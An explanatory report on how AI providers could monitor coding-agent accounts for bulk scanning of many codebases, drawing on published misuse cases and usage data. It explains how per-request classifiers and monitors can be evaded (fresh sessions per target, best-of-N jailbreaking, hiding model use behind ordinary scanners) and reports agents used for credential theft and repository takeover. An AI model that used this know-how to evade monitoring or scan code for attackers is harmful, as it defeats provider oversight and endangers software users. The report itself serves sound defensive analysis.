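# Monitoring AI coding accounts for bulk scanning of many codebases

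## Why a provider would watch how many codebases an account scans

An AI coding agent is a large language model connected to tools for working on software. It can list, open and search files, run programs and edit code. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The user gives the agent access to a codebase and an instruction in ordinary language. A codebase is the source code of one software project, usually kept in one repository. The agent then works in a loop. The model outputs a request to read a file or run a command, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses everything received so far to produce its next request. At the end, the agent reports what it found or changed. The model normally runs on the provider's computers, so the code the agent opens passes through the provider's systems, which makes monitoring possible.

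People also use these agents to find security flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, such as a login page that passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so users have no update to protect them. Older scanning programs mostly compare code with a list of known bad patterns, whereas an agent can follow a piece of data through several files and check whether an attacker could reach the flaw. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes Claude reading the surrounding code to confirm that a flaw is exploitable, merging findings that share a root cause, and ranking what is left by impact.

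The strongest models are now good at finding vulnerabilities. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 already published vulnerabilities in a company benchmark. An earlier test better shows how widely a model can search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, describes a test that used one standard instruction for about 830 entry points from 228 open-source projects. The model was asked to find a flaw, with no hints about where it lay, and start turning it into an attack. It got at least as far as a memory-safety crash in 78.7% of trials. That figure would be lower for software picked at random, because Anthropic chose entry points with known crashing inputs. Anthropic also ran the test with all safeguards off.

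Such work is dual use, meaning it can help both defenders and attackers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, calls this a dilemma at the heart of AI security. Maintainers of a web server can use a list of its flaws to fix them, while an attacker can use the same list to break in, and the agent does the same work to produce it in both cases.

### Four layers of safeguards

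Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026 and kept Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, for vetted organisations. In July 2026, Anthropic listed four layers of cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

Safety training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more strictly, and refuse more dual-use work, for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

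A real-time classifier is a smaller AI system that judges a request or reply as it happens and can block it. Anthropic uses two stages on Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). It passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. After a block, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces, so the user doesn't usually see a refusal.

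Access controls determine who can use which version of a model, and Anthropic relaxes the blocks for security professionals whose identity and work it has checked. Offline monitoring happens after the event. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hierarchical summarisation, which condenses each interaction into a summary and then analyses the summaries together for concerns about the account as a whole. Anthropic's investigators also compare signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in activity, with typical account usage. Offline monitoring is the only one of these safeguards that covers what an account does over days or weeks, because training and classifiers act on the current conversation and access controls act on the user's identity.

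### What the classifiers block and allow

The July 2026 account sorts cybersecurity work into four categories and gives examples of each. Vulnerabilities turn up in three of them.

| Category | Examples | Work on vulnerabilities | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, moving stolen data out of a network | None on the list | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, gaining extra privileges on a system | "High-uplift" finding; writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
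| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, testing cryptographic protocols | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, log analysis, incident response | Fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Uplift is the extra ability a model gives a person beyond what other available tools would give, so whether a finding counts as "high-uplift" depends on what those tools can already do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A model that found it before then would have given an attacker something new, but finding it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it.

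Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking in the low-risk row the safety margin. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately sets classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. With a wider margin, the classifiers miss fewer dangerous requests but interrupt more honest ones. The margin also limits the effect of small failures, because a user who slightly tricks the classifier tends to get answers only to the harmless requests in the margin, not to the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 wider than for any earlier model.

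Two months later, Anthropic changed its rules on vulnerability finding. Fable 5.1 allows users at every level of access to search for flaws in source code, the human-readable text of a program, but blocks the search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships. The system card explains that defenders usually have the source, whereas a person examining a binary is more often an attacker without it. It is hard to tell how this fits with the July rule on high-uplift finding, since Anthropic still lists the high-risk category among the things it blocks for general users, but ordinary requests to check source code for flaws are now allowed. Anthropic loosened its restrictions further in November with Fable 5.2, and Pogorelec reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% in early testing. Penetration testing and exploit generation remain blocked.

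### A pattern that no single request contains

Suppose an account asks an agent to look for security flaws in a small open-source calendar program. The request is low-risk dual use, and Fable 5.1 should allow it. The account then makes the same request for a payment library and a hospital booking system, and by the end of the week it has done so for 400 unrelated projects. This is a bulk scan, the use of an AI tool to search many codebases for flaws or secrets in a short time. Its distinguishing feature is breadth, the number of distinct codebases an account works on in a set period. Any one of the 400 requests could have come from a maintainer checking the project before a release.

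A stricter classifier would not help, because it scores each request separately. If the calendar request scores below the blocking threshold, most of the other 399 will too, since the wording is identical and the material is similar. If the provider lowers the threshold enough to catch them, it also blocks 400 honest maintainers who each asked about one project. The two situations differ in how many requests came from one account and how the projects relate to each other, and the score includes neither piece of information.

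A classifier that reads a whole conversation could detect the breadth if the operator ran all 400 searches in one long session, and Anthropic did weight its classifier training towards long-running agent tasks. But an operator can avoid this by opening a fresh session for each codebase. The July test of uplift doesn't measure breadth either. It measures how hard a given flaw is to find, so 400 easy flaws in neglected projects would still count as 400 low-risk findings.

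Anthropic has made the general form of this argument several times. Its page about *Covered Models*, its term for models that need extra safeguards, states that "some forms of misuse only become detectable across many requests". The examples in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* are espionage, data extortion and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic cited automated influence operations as behaviour that may look like a violation only in aggregate. OpenAI has a related safeguard for self-harm and violence, which combines safety signals from several conversations. None of these passages mentions scanning many codebases. Applying the argument to bulk scanning is a fairly short inference, since a bulk scan, like the documented cases, consists of acts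 that are acceptable individually but worrying in total.

To monitor how many codebases an account scans, a provider needs a record of the account's activity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests. Business customers with strict privacy duties objected, and Anthropic relaxed the requirement in September. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported the change, though its title overstates it. Under the November version of its Covered Models page, Anthropic still stores prompts and outputs for 30 days by default. For a limited time, it also offers eligible customers zero data retention for their own internal applications, which means it does not store those prompts and outputs.

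### The harm, and the case for scanning widely

A provider's first fear is that an attacker will build a private stock of unreported flaws. Scanning many codebases is most useful to an attacker who will accept any target. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a search finds a usable zero-day in one project out of twenty. An attacker trying to break into one particular company has a 5% chance of finding a way in through one codebase, while one who searches 400 codebases can expect to find about twenty flaws. They can hold these flaws for months because nobody else knows to fix them.

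Fable's block on exploits offers some protection here, but an attacker can take a flaw it finds and write the exploit by hand or with a different model. Writing the exploit is no longer much of an obstacle for the best models. In a test with 50 groups of known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials, against 131 for Claude Opus 5, according to the same system card. Anthropic had removed the browser's process sandbox and other outer defences for the test, so these were not complete attacks on a real user's browser. The results still suggest that an attacker who has a strong model without safeguards will be limited more by the supply of flaws than by the skill to exploit them.

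The second fear is that someone will use the account to collect passwords, access keys and other credentials that programmers have left in code by mistake. An attacker can use a working key without an exploit, so most of the harm comes from the search itself. Credential theft is in the high-risk category, but checking one's own code for forgotten passwords is a routine security practice, and the two requests can be worded identically.

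However, a long tradition in computer security holds that the more people look for flaws, the safer software becomes. Anthropic and the US government both hold that finding vulnerabilities and reporting them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic also funds wide scanning. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for groups that patch open-source projects or automate the scanning and patching of open-source software. A recipient who did this well might look just like the account in the invented case if judged by breadth alone. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra's cyber abilities would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses.

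There is some evidence that repeated scanning cleans up a codebase. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Anthropic in a statement quoted by Pogorelec that each round of work with successive Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". He also said in it that the newest model had roughly doubled Mozilla's discovery figures over its predecessor, so there were still bugs to find. Mozilla is a favourable case because it scans its own product and has the staff to repair what the model finds. The traditional argument is about both finding and disclosing flaws. If a scanner's operator never reports a flaw, the software stays as weak as before and one more person knows about it. The main question is therefore what happens to the findings, which a provider mostly cannot see because the report to a maintainer (or the sale to a criminal) happens outside the tool.

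### No published rule counts codebases

No AI provider appears to publish a rule based on the number of codebases that an account scans. The published rules depend on permission, purpose and type of activity. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to discover or exploit vulnerabilities in systems, networks or applications without the system owner's authorisation, and it exempts work on systems that the user owns or operates. Its closest provision to a limit on scale is a ban on building automated tools to compromise many systems without authorisation, which covers breaking into systems, not reading code. The permission test is also hard to apply to open-source software, since a person who downloads a public project and searches it on a private laptop arguably needs no one's authorisation.

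On its *Cyber Verification Program* page, updated in October 2026, Anthropic tells ordinary users that they may look for vulnerabilities "in your own source code", which is again a limit based on ownership. The classifiers for Fable 5.1 distinguish between source code and binaries. A classifier can easily recognise source code but cannot reliably determine who owns it. The number of codebases an account scans gives some evidence of ownership, because a person may well own the one codebase they opened but almost certainly does not own four hundred unrelated ones. A security firm or a large company could still have permission to search that many.

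OpenAI's stricter refusals for high-risk users show that a provider can tie a model's behaviour to an account's history, but the safety overview of the Astra card does not give the criteria for flagging a user as high-risk. Anthropic treats the number of targets as an aggravating factor in one place, its draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It scores a technique that works on many targets higher because it considers such a technique far more damaging than one that works once. Either company may already count codebases internally, for example among the unusual spikes that Anthropic's investigators look for, and would have a reason not to disclose this, since an operator who knew the limit could stay just below it.

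## What bulk code analysis has looked like in known misuse

Published accounts of real attacks give some idea of what counting codebases would have caught. The fullest is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Three of the actors, which Anthropic labels Generative Threat Groups (GTGs), searched software for flaws or credentials on a large scale, but none is a clear example of an AI agent reading through hundreds of codebases. GTG-50014 and GTG-50029 seem to have used ordinary programs for the wide searching. GTG-10007 had agents study code closely, but only the code of a few products.

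All three actors used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Fable's safeguards may be part of the reason, but Fable had also been generally available for only about the last three months of the period. A provider that counted codebases only on its strongest model would have missed all three actors.

### 1.8 million apps and an ordinary scanner

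GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of criminals who are suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One French-speaking operator used ten rented cloud machines to run a pipeline that downloaded 1.8 million distinct Android app packages from several app stores, decompiled them into something close to readable source code, and searched the results for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. The pipeline sent verified credentials straight to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types of source. A separate tool gathered stolen access tokens for GitHub, where many projects keep their code. The pipeline and this tool together supplied the credentials for most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic links to this operator.

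The breadth is enormous, even if some of the packages were different versions of the same app. But Anthropic credits the search to TruffleHog, a widely used open-source program that recognises credentials mostly by their format and can test whether they still work. Anthropic's account does not show Claude reading the decompiled apps. Paganini (2026) goes further than Anthropic, at least in its title, *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps*. Anthropic does write of the same collective that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work", but that sentence is about another affiliate's theft of some 2,100 sets of cloud access tokens. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also connects it to that theft.

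What a provider could have seen depends on Claude's role in the pipeline, which Anthropic does not specify. If Claude only helped to write the pipeline, the account would have shown one codebase, the pipeline's own, which would not have stood out in a count of codebases. The code itself would have been much stronger evidence of misuse, since few legitimate programs download hundreds of thousands of apps and extract their keys. If an agent also operated the pipeline, Anthropic's systems would have received the commands and the scanner's output, perhaps including long lists of app names, but little of the apps' code. The apps themselves would have passed through the provider's systems, and pushed the count towards 1.8 million, only if the model had read the decompiled files.

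Cost makes that last possibility unlikely. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that reading one decompiled app takes 50,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Reading all 1.8 million apps would then take 90 billion tokens, whereas a pattern-matching scanner needs only some computer time. A sensible operator would run the scanner on everything and use the model only for odd cases, such as working out which service an unfamiliar key opens. If one app in a thousand needed the model, the provider would see material from 1,800 apps. That is still a large number, but the material might be only a few lines from each app, and a counter that only records when an agent opens a whole repository would miss it.

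Anthropic also does not say how long the pipeline ran. The case therefore gives a total but no rate to set a limit by.

### Thousands of decompile calls on a few products

GTG-10007 worked in almost the opposite way. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, who carried out espionage against roughly fifty organisations. Alongside the break-ins, they ran a research programme to find unknown vulnerabilities, centred on one major security product of the kind organisations install to detect intruders. They found several previously unknown flaws in it and confirmed them in their own lab. They also studied several families of network and security appliances, which are dedicated devices, such as firewalls, that connect and protect a network.

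An agent received decompiled parts of a product through a connected tool, traced how they called one another, and formed a theory about where a flaw might be. The workflow then wrote exploit code, tested it on a lab copy, and tried again until something worked. Other agents examined separate components in parallel. Saved notes carried findings between sessions, so the research could continue while the operators were away. According to Anthropic, the research involved thousands of decompile calls, mostly in long unbroken runs, and one workflow on network appliances produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

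The word "possible" matters because Anthropic does not say how many of the dozen turned out to be real. CyberScoop describes two Chinese undergraduates running the whole exploit operation, but Anthropic identifies two undergraduates among an unstated number of operators.

In this case the model did read code, since Claude had to receive the decompiled text to reason about it, and Anthropic knew the traffic well enough to describe the order of the calls. Even so, a count of codebases would probably have missed the group. One security product and several families of appliances might come to ten or twenty codebases over some months (a guess, since Anthropic gives no total), and plenty of ordinary developers work on that many. The group's activity was unusual in how much work it did on each codebase and in running day and night.

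Another actor in the same report, GTG-20006, worked on even fewer targets, analyzing only one product in part of its operation. The actor, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, stole a software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. It learned the product's architecture, its suppliers and details of an unannounced model.

An account that scans few codebases can still cause serious harm, because many organisations run the same appliance and one flaw in it can open many networks. GTG-10007 tried exploits against appliances belonging to several governments. An attacker with a dozen real zero-days in such devices may be better equipped than one with twenty flaws in small open-source projects. A low codebase count is therefore no reason to clear an account, though a high one can be a reason to look more closely.

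Fable 5.1's block on searching compiled software fits this case better than monitoring for bulk scanning, because it applies however few products the user examines and most of the material GTG-10007 studied was compiled. The block would not have stopped the group on the older models it used.

### Exposed keys in public containers

In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the actor got inside at least 14 of them. Before the break-ins, the actor built a scanner that searched public containers for exposed API keys and checked whether the keys worked, which is the part of the case closest to bulk scanning. A container is a package holding a program and everything it needs to run, and developers often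 publish containers for others to download. An API key is a credential that gives one program access to another service, such as an AI model.

As with the Android apps, a custom program did the searching. Anthropic does not give the number of containers or say whether Claude helped write the scanner. If Claude did, the provider would again have seen the tool's source code and any output the actor pasted in while fixing it. The campaign also used stolen keys, so its activity appeared under the key owners' accounts.

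Elsewhere in this campaign, the actor used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. The exploit succeeded against at least four sites, so again a search of a single codebase led to several victims. Some of the actor's agents also reviewed code, but there is no sign that they read hundreds of unrelated projects.

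These two harvesting cases suggest why a provider might seldom see a bulk scan for credentials. Keys have recognisable formats, so simple programs can find them easily. Such programs have more trouble finding subtle vulnerabilities, which gives an attacker more reason to use a model for those. If bulk scanning by AI agents becomes common, it will probably be used to search for vulnerabilities before it is used to search for keys. This is an inference from how the tools work, and no published case confirms it.

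### A bot that searched public repositories

In a case closer to this pattern, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw scanned public repositories between 21 February and 2 March 2026. It looked for weaknesses in their GitHub Actions workflows, the scripts that a project runs automatically when, for example, somebody proposes a change. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, counted at least seven repositories that it then attacked, including some belonging to Microsoft and DataDog. The account ran its own code in most of them. In one popular project it stole a token that allowed it to change the code, and it took over the repository of Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation, also described an automated campaign that was scanning public repositories and stealing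 credentials.

The account's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5". By its own description, it scanned for weaknesses using an index of 47 patterns, verified what it found and produced a demonstration attack. If that is true, one agent was running the same search on many unrelated projects, which a count of codebases should detect.

However, a provider would need to know which model was used and how much code it saw, and the evidence establishes neither. The only evidence that Claude was involved is the account's profile, which anybody could have written, and Robinson does not name a model in the warning. Sharma reports how many repositories the account attacked but not how many it scanned, which may have been far more. Even if the account was run by an AI agent, the agent might have used a simple program to pick out promising repositories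 and shown the model only those. Workflow files are also short, so an agent could check one without opening the rest of the project. Depending on the setup, Anthropic could have seen anywhere from seven codebases to thousands.

A "security research" label also calls for caution, because someone can claim to be a researcher while using the account to steal tokens. An unverified purpose does little to explain why an account is scanning many codebases.

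### Scanning code and scanning live systems

News stories use "scanning" for two activities that leave different traces. Code scanning means reading a program's source code or decompiled code. The person doing it works on a copy, so the software's owner may notice only a download. Network scanning means sending traffic to other people's computers to find out which services answer and whether they have weaknesses. The owners of those computers can record the traffic, and sometimes they block it.

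The 8 September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers misuse of Google's Gemini and other companies' AI tools, describes a case of the network kind from the second quarter of 2026. Google calls it "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign in under six hours", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker, who was probably after money, first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure. There the attacker built a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned for and collected thousands of credentials, fixed their own technical problems and rotated their internet addresses without an operator. The traffic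 left from the victim's own addresses, so other organisations would have seen it coming from a legitimate source.

A count of codebases would have shown very little about this attack, although the attacker used a coding tool. An agent that probes 10,000 machines receives addresses and short replies, and the only codebase in the session may be the folder that holds its scripts. To measure the attack's breadth, a provider would have to count the machines or organisations the agent contacts.

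In a similar case from Anthropic's report, GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating one successful method with slight changes for each target. The repetition across unrelated targets resembles a bulk scan, but the targets were live systems rather than codebases. A provider that counted such cases as evidence of code scanning would overestimate how often attackers read code in bulk.

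One operation can both analyze code and target live systems. GTG-10007 ran its appliance research alongside a separate workflow that mapped the internet-facing systems of foreign governments and more than a dozen Chinese companies. Hackerbot-claw moved from reading repositories to attacking them. Even checking a key found in an app involves a live service, because the only sure way to learn whether the key works is to try it. A provider can learn more from that step than from the code reading. A researcher and a thief may both search many codebases for exposed keys, but a researcher without the owners' permission has much less reason to log in with them.

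### The cases side by side

The table's breadth and depth entries come from the published accounts unless marked as estimates. The last column is mostly inference, because Anthropic describes the traffic only for GTG-10007.

| Case | Breadth | Depth | Target type | Traces the AI provider could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014, one operator | 1.8 million app packages, over an unstated period | Shallow: pattern search by TruffleHog | Android apps | Perhaps the pipeline's own code, scanner commands and output; no sign that the apps' code reached the model |
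| GTG-10007, vulnerability research | A few products (estimate: ten or twenty codebases) | Very deep: thousands of decompile calls, plus lab testing | Security software and network appliances | Long runs of decompile calls, exploit code, activity at all hours |
| GTG-50029, key search | Unstated number of containers | Shallow: search for keys and a check that they work | Public containers | Perhaps the scanner's code, under the accounts of the stolen keys' owners |
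| Hackerbot-claw | Unstated number scanned, at least seven attacked | Probably shallow until it picked a target | Workflow files in public repositories | If it did run on Claude: similar requests about many repositories, then attack code |
| Google's six-hour campaign | No codebases reported; thousands of credentials taken | Not applicable | Live systems | Network commands and replies, harvested credentials |

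Only the first four rows involve searching code, and the published evidence doesn't show a model reading a large number of codebases in any of them. Four cases are too few to estimate how common bulk scanning is or what rate is typical. Before choosing a limit, a provider would also need to know how many honest accounts read as many codebases as a bulk scanner does, and these cases provide no data on that.

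The companies also chose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity it had identified. It could only pick from operations it had noticed, and most of these involved victims, stolen data or extortion demands. Someone who quietly searched 400 public projects and kept the flaws they found would leave none of these signs, at least until the first attack. The lack of a clear published case may therefore mean that attackers rarely work this way, perhaps because cheap scanners already find enough credentials, or that nobody has been looking for it.

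*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) draws on prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from attackers' own machines, which were running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Such logs can include operations that AI providers missed or did not publish, but they cover only the attackers whose machines Talos could get data from.

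## Telling bulk scanning from dependency audits, single-project work and authorised research

An honest user can also open several hundred codebases in a week, so a high count alone does not show misuse. A provider can learn more from how the codebases relate to one another and what the agent does in each. The four accounts below are invented, and the provider observes each for seven days.

- Account A audits dependencies. It opens 420 codebases, of which 410 are one project and its dependencies.
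- Account B works on one project and opens 12 of its dependencies, which makes 13 codebases.
- Account C gives the agent the same flaw-finding prompt for 420 codebases. At most 9 of them are related, and the account's owner reports nothing to maintainers.
- Account D does what C does, but it belongs to a security firm that reports its findings.

### How a dependency audit reaches hundreds of codebases

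A dependency is outside code that a project needs to run, such as a library for reading image files. Developers list the packages they want, called direct dependencies, in a manifest, which is a file with a standard name and format (package.json in JavaScript, for example). Each of these packages has its own manifest listing further packages, which may need others in turn. The project therefore also has indirect dependencies that its developers never chose. A program called a package manager reads the manifests and downloads everything. Many package managers then write a lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency so that the next installation gives the same result.

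A project can depend on many more packages than it declares. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, gives the example of a Java project that declares 8 dependencies and ends up with 127 packages. Arafat also worked out the full dependencies of 500 popular projects, 50 from each of ten package systems. JavaScript projects had the most, about 84 on average, of which 31 were direct. Java projects averaged 80, but only about 5 were direct. Projects in CocoaPods, a package system for Apple devices, averaged roughly one. The counts also varied widely within each system. For JavaScript, the standard deviation was 135, well above the average.

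Account A's 409 dependencies would be high for that sample, but Arafat chose mostly libraries and frameworks, and a finished application usually combines many of those. Black Duck, which sells dependency-checking tools, gives an average of over 1,200 dependencies per open-source project in its 2025 report. The two averages probably cover different kinds of project, but both are compatible with an audit of one application involving 400 packages. The number of codebases will be somewhat smaller, since one repository often produces several packages. In Arafat's Java example, spring-web, spring-webmvc and spring-core all come from the same repository.

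A basic audit needs only the names and versions of these packages, not their code. The agent reads the lock file or, if there isn't one (Java, Python and .NET projects often lack one), gets the full list from the package manager. It looks up each name and version in a database of known flaws and reports the matches. If a newer version fixes a flaw, the agent changes the version number in the manifest, reinstalls the packages and runs the project's tests. Hundreds of package names pass through the provider's systems, but the agent has opened only one codebase. A provider that counted every name in a lock file as a codebase would flag many ordinary developers.

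Account A is therefore doing a more thorough kind of audit, and there are good reasons to do one. A known flaw may sit in a function that the project never calls, and the agent has to read both the dependency and the code that uses it to find out. The databases also contain only flaws that somebody has reported, so a package with no entry may be safe or nobody may have looked. *No Vulnerability Data, No Problem* (2024) examined 163,207 packages but could calculate how quickly each one replaced vulnerable dependencies for only 22,513 of them, because vulnerability data was missing for the rest. Attackers have also slipped malicious code into trusted packages, including the JavaScript packages event-stream and ua-parser-js, and a lookup cannot catch that until someone else has noticed it.

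In a thorough dependency audit, the agent reads one manifest or lock file near the start, and nearly every codebase it opens afterwards is listed there, often in the exact version the lock file gives. Between dependencies, it returns to the main project to check whether it uses the risky function. The dependency share, the fraction of an account's codebases that belong to one project and its dependencies, is 98% for account A and at most 2% for account C.

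The measure can mislead in both directions. A consultant who audits ten clients' projects, each with 42 codebases and no overlap, also opens 420 codebases, but each project accounts for only 10% of them, so the consultant looks more like C than A. An attacker who wants to break into one company might search for zero-days in everything its product depends on, and would look just like A. Someone could also write a manifest that lists 400 unrelated targets and ask the agent to "audit" an otherwise empty project. A provider could catch this by checking whether the project contains code that uses the packages.

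### What ordinary work on one project looks like

Developers return to the same code repeatedly. *Codified Context* (2026) documents 283 agent sessions on a single codebase over 70 days, with 2,801 prompts from people and 16,522 turns that agents took on their own. That averages about 28 sessions and 280 prompts a week. Account C would send 420 prompts in its week if it sent one per codebase. These totals are close enough that a provider watching only request volume would have trouble telling the two apart. The difference is that Account C's prompts are spread across 420 codebases instead of one.

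*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) gives the best public picture of what happens inside such sessions, with almost 18,000 of them collected from more than 700 public repositories. Agents typically began by reading and searching files, then moved on to edits and build commands. More than 45% of their tool calls (the model's individual requests to open a file or run something) were shell commands, mostly for handling files and recording changes. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. Account B's sessions should show much the same pattern of edits, failed tests, complaints and further edits. A person who runs one fixed prompt over 420 codebases has little reason to correct the agent's work on any of them.

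Other collections also show repeated sessions in the same repository. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions in 1,639 repositories, or about 13 per repository, though some of its data comes from *SWE-chat*. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 635,886 sessions in 40,565 popular repositories, or about 16 per repository, and nearly all of those sessions are by GitHub's Copilot agent.

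These figures are sessions per repository, but a provider needs to know how many repositories each account opens. The collections also probably miss bulk scans. Baumann and colleagues, for instance, took logs from projects whose developers chose to record their sessions, and a stranger who downloads and scans a project leaves no log there. The data therefore describes account B well but can't be used to estimate how rare account C is.

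A long session is only weak evidence of single-project work. Claude Code sessions average 52 tool calls in *TraceDance* (2026). *TraceLab* (2026) reports averages of more than nine requests per session and about 11 tool calls per request, which imply around 100 tool calls per session. A serious search for a zero-day can easily take that many. A long session helps rule out a quick search for passwords, but a patient attacker may run a long session on every target.

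The other is the presence of edits. In a quarter of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the human wrote all the code that went into the project, and the agent helped in other ways, such as explaining code or finding a bug. Understanding existing code was the most common specific request, at 18% of prompts. A single session without edits is therefore normal, but it is much less normal for a developer to open 420 codebases and change none of them. One would expect that pattern from a security researcher.

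### Research that covers thousands of repositories

Some honest work has no main project. *Hunt Them All* describes how Oliveira and Fiser, working for the security company Trend Micro, used AI agents to search more than 19,000 public repositories. Each repository held an MCP server, a program that connects AI models to an outside tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol standard.

Oliveira and Fiser began with an agent that ran on Google's Gemini, could open the source code and looked for every possible vulnerability. It flagged 17,558. Spot checks showed that it was reporting almost anything that might be a problem, despite instructions not to. They then gave the same model a more critical prompt, which left just over 15,000. They passed a random sample of 2,287 to a second agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and kept 438. They checked those by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable,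 about 4% of the random sample. In more than half of the 438, the agent had ignored the surrounding context. For example, it had reported a way to write to a database in a program that already allowed its users to do so.

From this they estimate that the 19,000 repositories contain about 770 exploitable vulnerabilities, with a range of 600 to 1,650. But they mistakenly multiply the 4%, which is a share of findings, by the number of repositories. Multiplying it by the 15,000 findings that remained after the second pass gives about 610, near the bottom of their range. Even 610 exploitable vulnerabilities would be valuable to someone who kept them private, but most of the work lies in finding them among the 15,000 findings.

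The two AI providers would have seen very different parts of the project. Google's systems received code from thousands of unrelated repositories along with a request to find flaws, which is what account C looks like. Anthropic's received only the code needed to check 2,287 findings, so its repository count would have been far lower. Neither provider could see the manual review. Oliveira and Fiser do not mention telling the maintainers about the 93 flaws, so even the finished study does not show whether the project resembles C or D in that respect. Their employer does report flaws in other work. TrendAI, the Trend Micro brand under which they publish, credits another of its AI systems with more than 60 published CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). Over 100 more flaws were awaiting disclosure.

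Academic projects can cover even more codebases. *TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by Singapore Management University and a Singaporean government agency that had examined code from over 127,000 GitHub repositories by March 2026. It found 203 zero-days, and the developers confirmed and fixed all of them. The system examines one function at a time as developers submit changes. It first compares each function with a database of known vulnerable code. A model trained by the team then screens the functions that do not match, and only those it flags as suspicious go to four language-model agents, which debate them in a mock trial. If those agents ran on a commercial model, its provider would receive scattered functions and might never see a whole codebase.

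Some large studies barely need an AI provider. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) surveyed more than 180 million repositories for signs of AI use from commit records and file names, without analysing the code itself. Researchers who don't need to judge the code will usually choose a cheaper method like this. An AI provider's logs therefore contain only some of the legitimate work across many codebases, mostly searches for flaws.

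Bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in other people's software and report them for a reward or recognition, work in a similar way on a smaller scale. Many companies publish rules on what hunters may test. Open-source projects typically invite anyone to probe their code, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). A hunter who finds one mistake will often search for the same mistake elsewhere, using the same prompt on many codebases. AI providers cannot see what some hunters do, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites an October 2026 post in which the security firm Tenzai credits such a model with powering the top-ranked research operation in HackerOne's disclosure programmes.

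### Organisations that scan their own software

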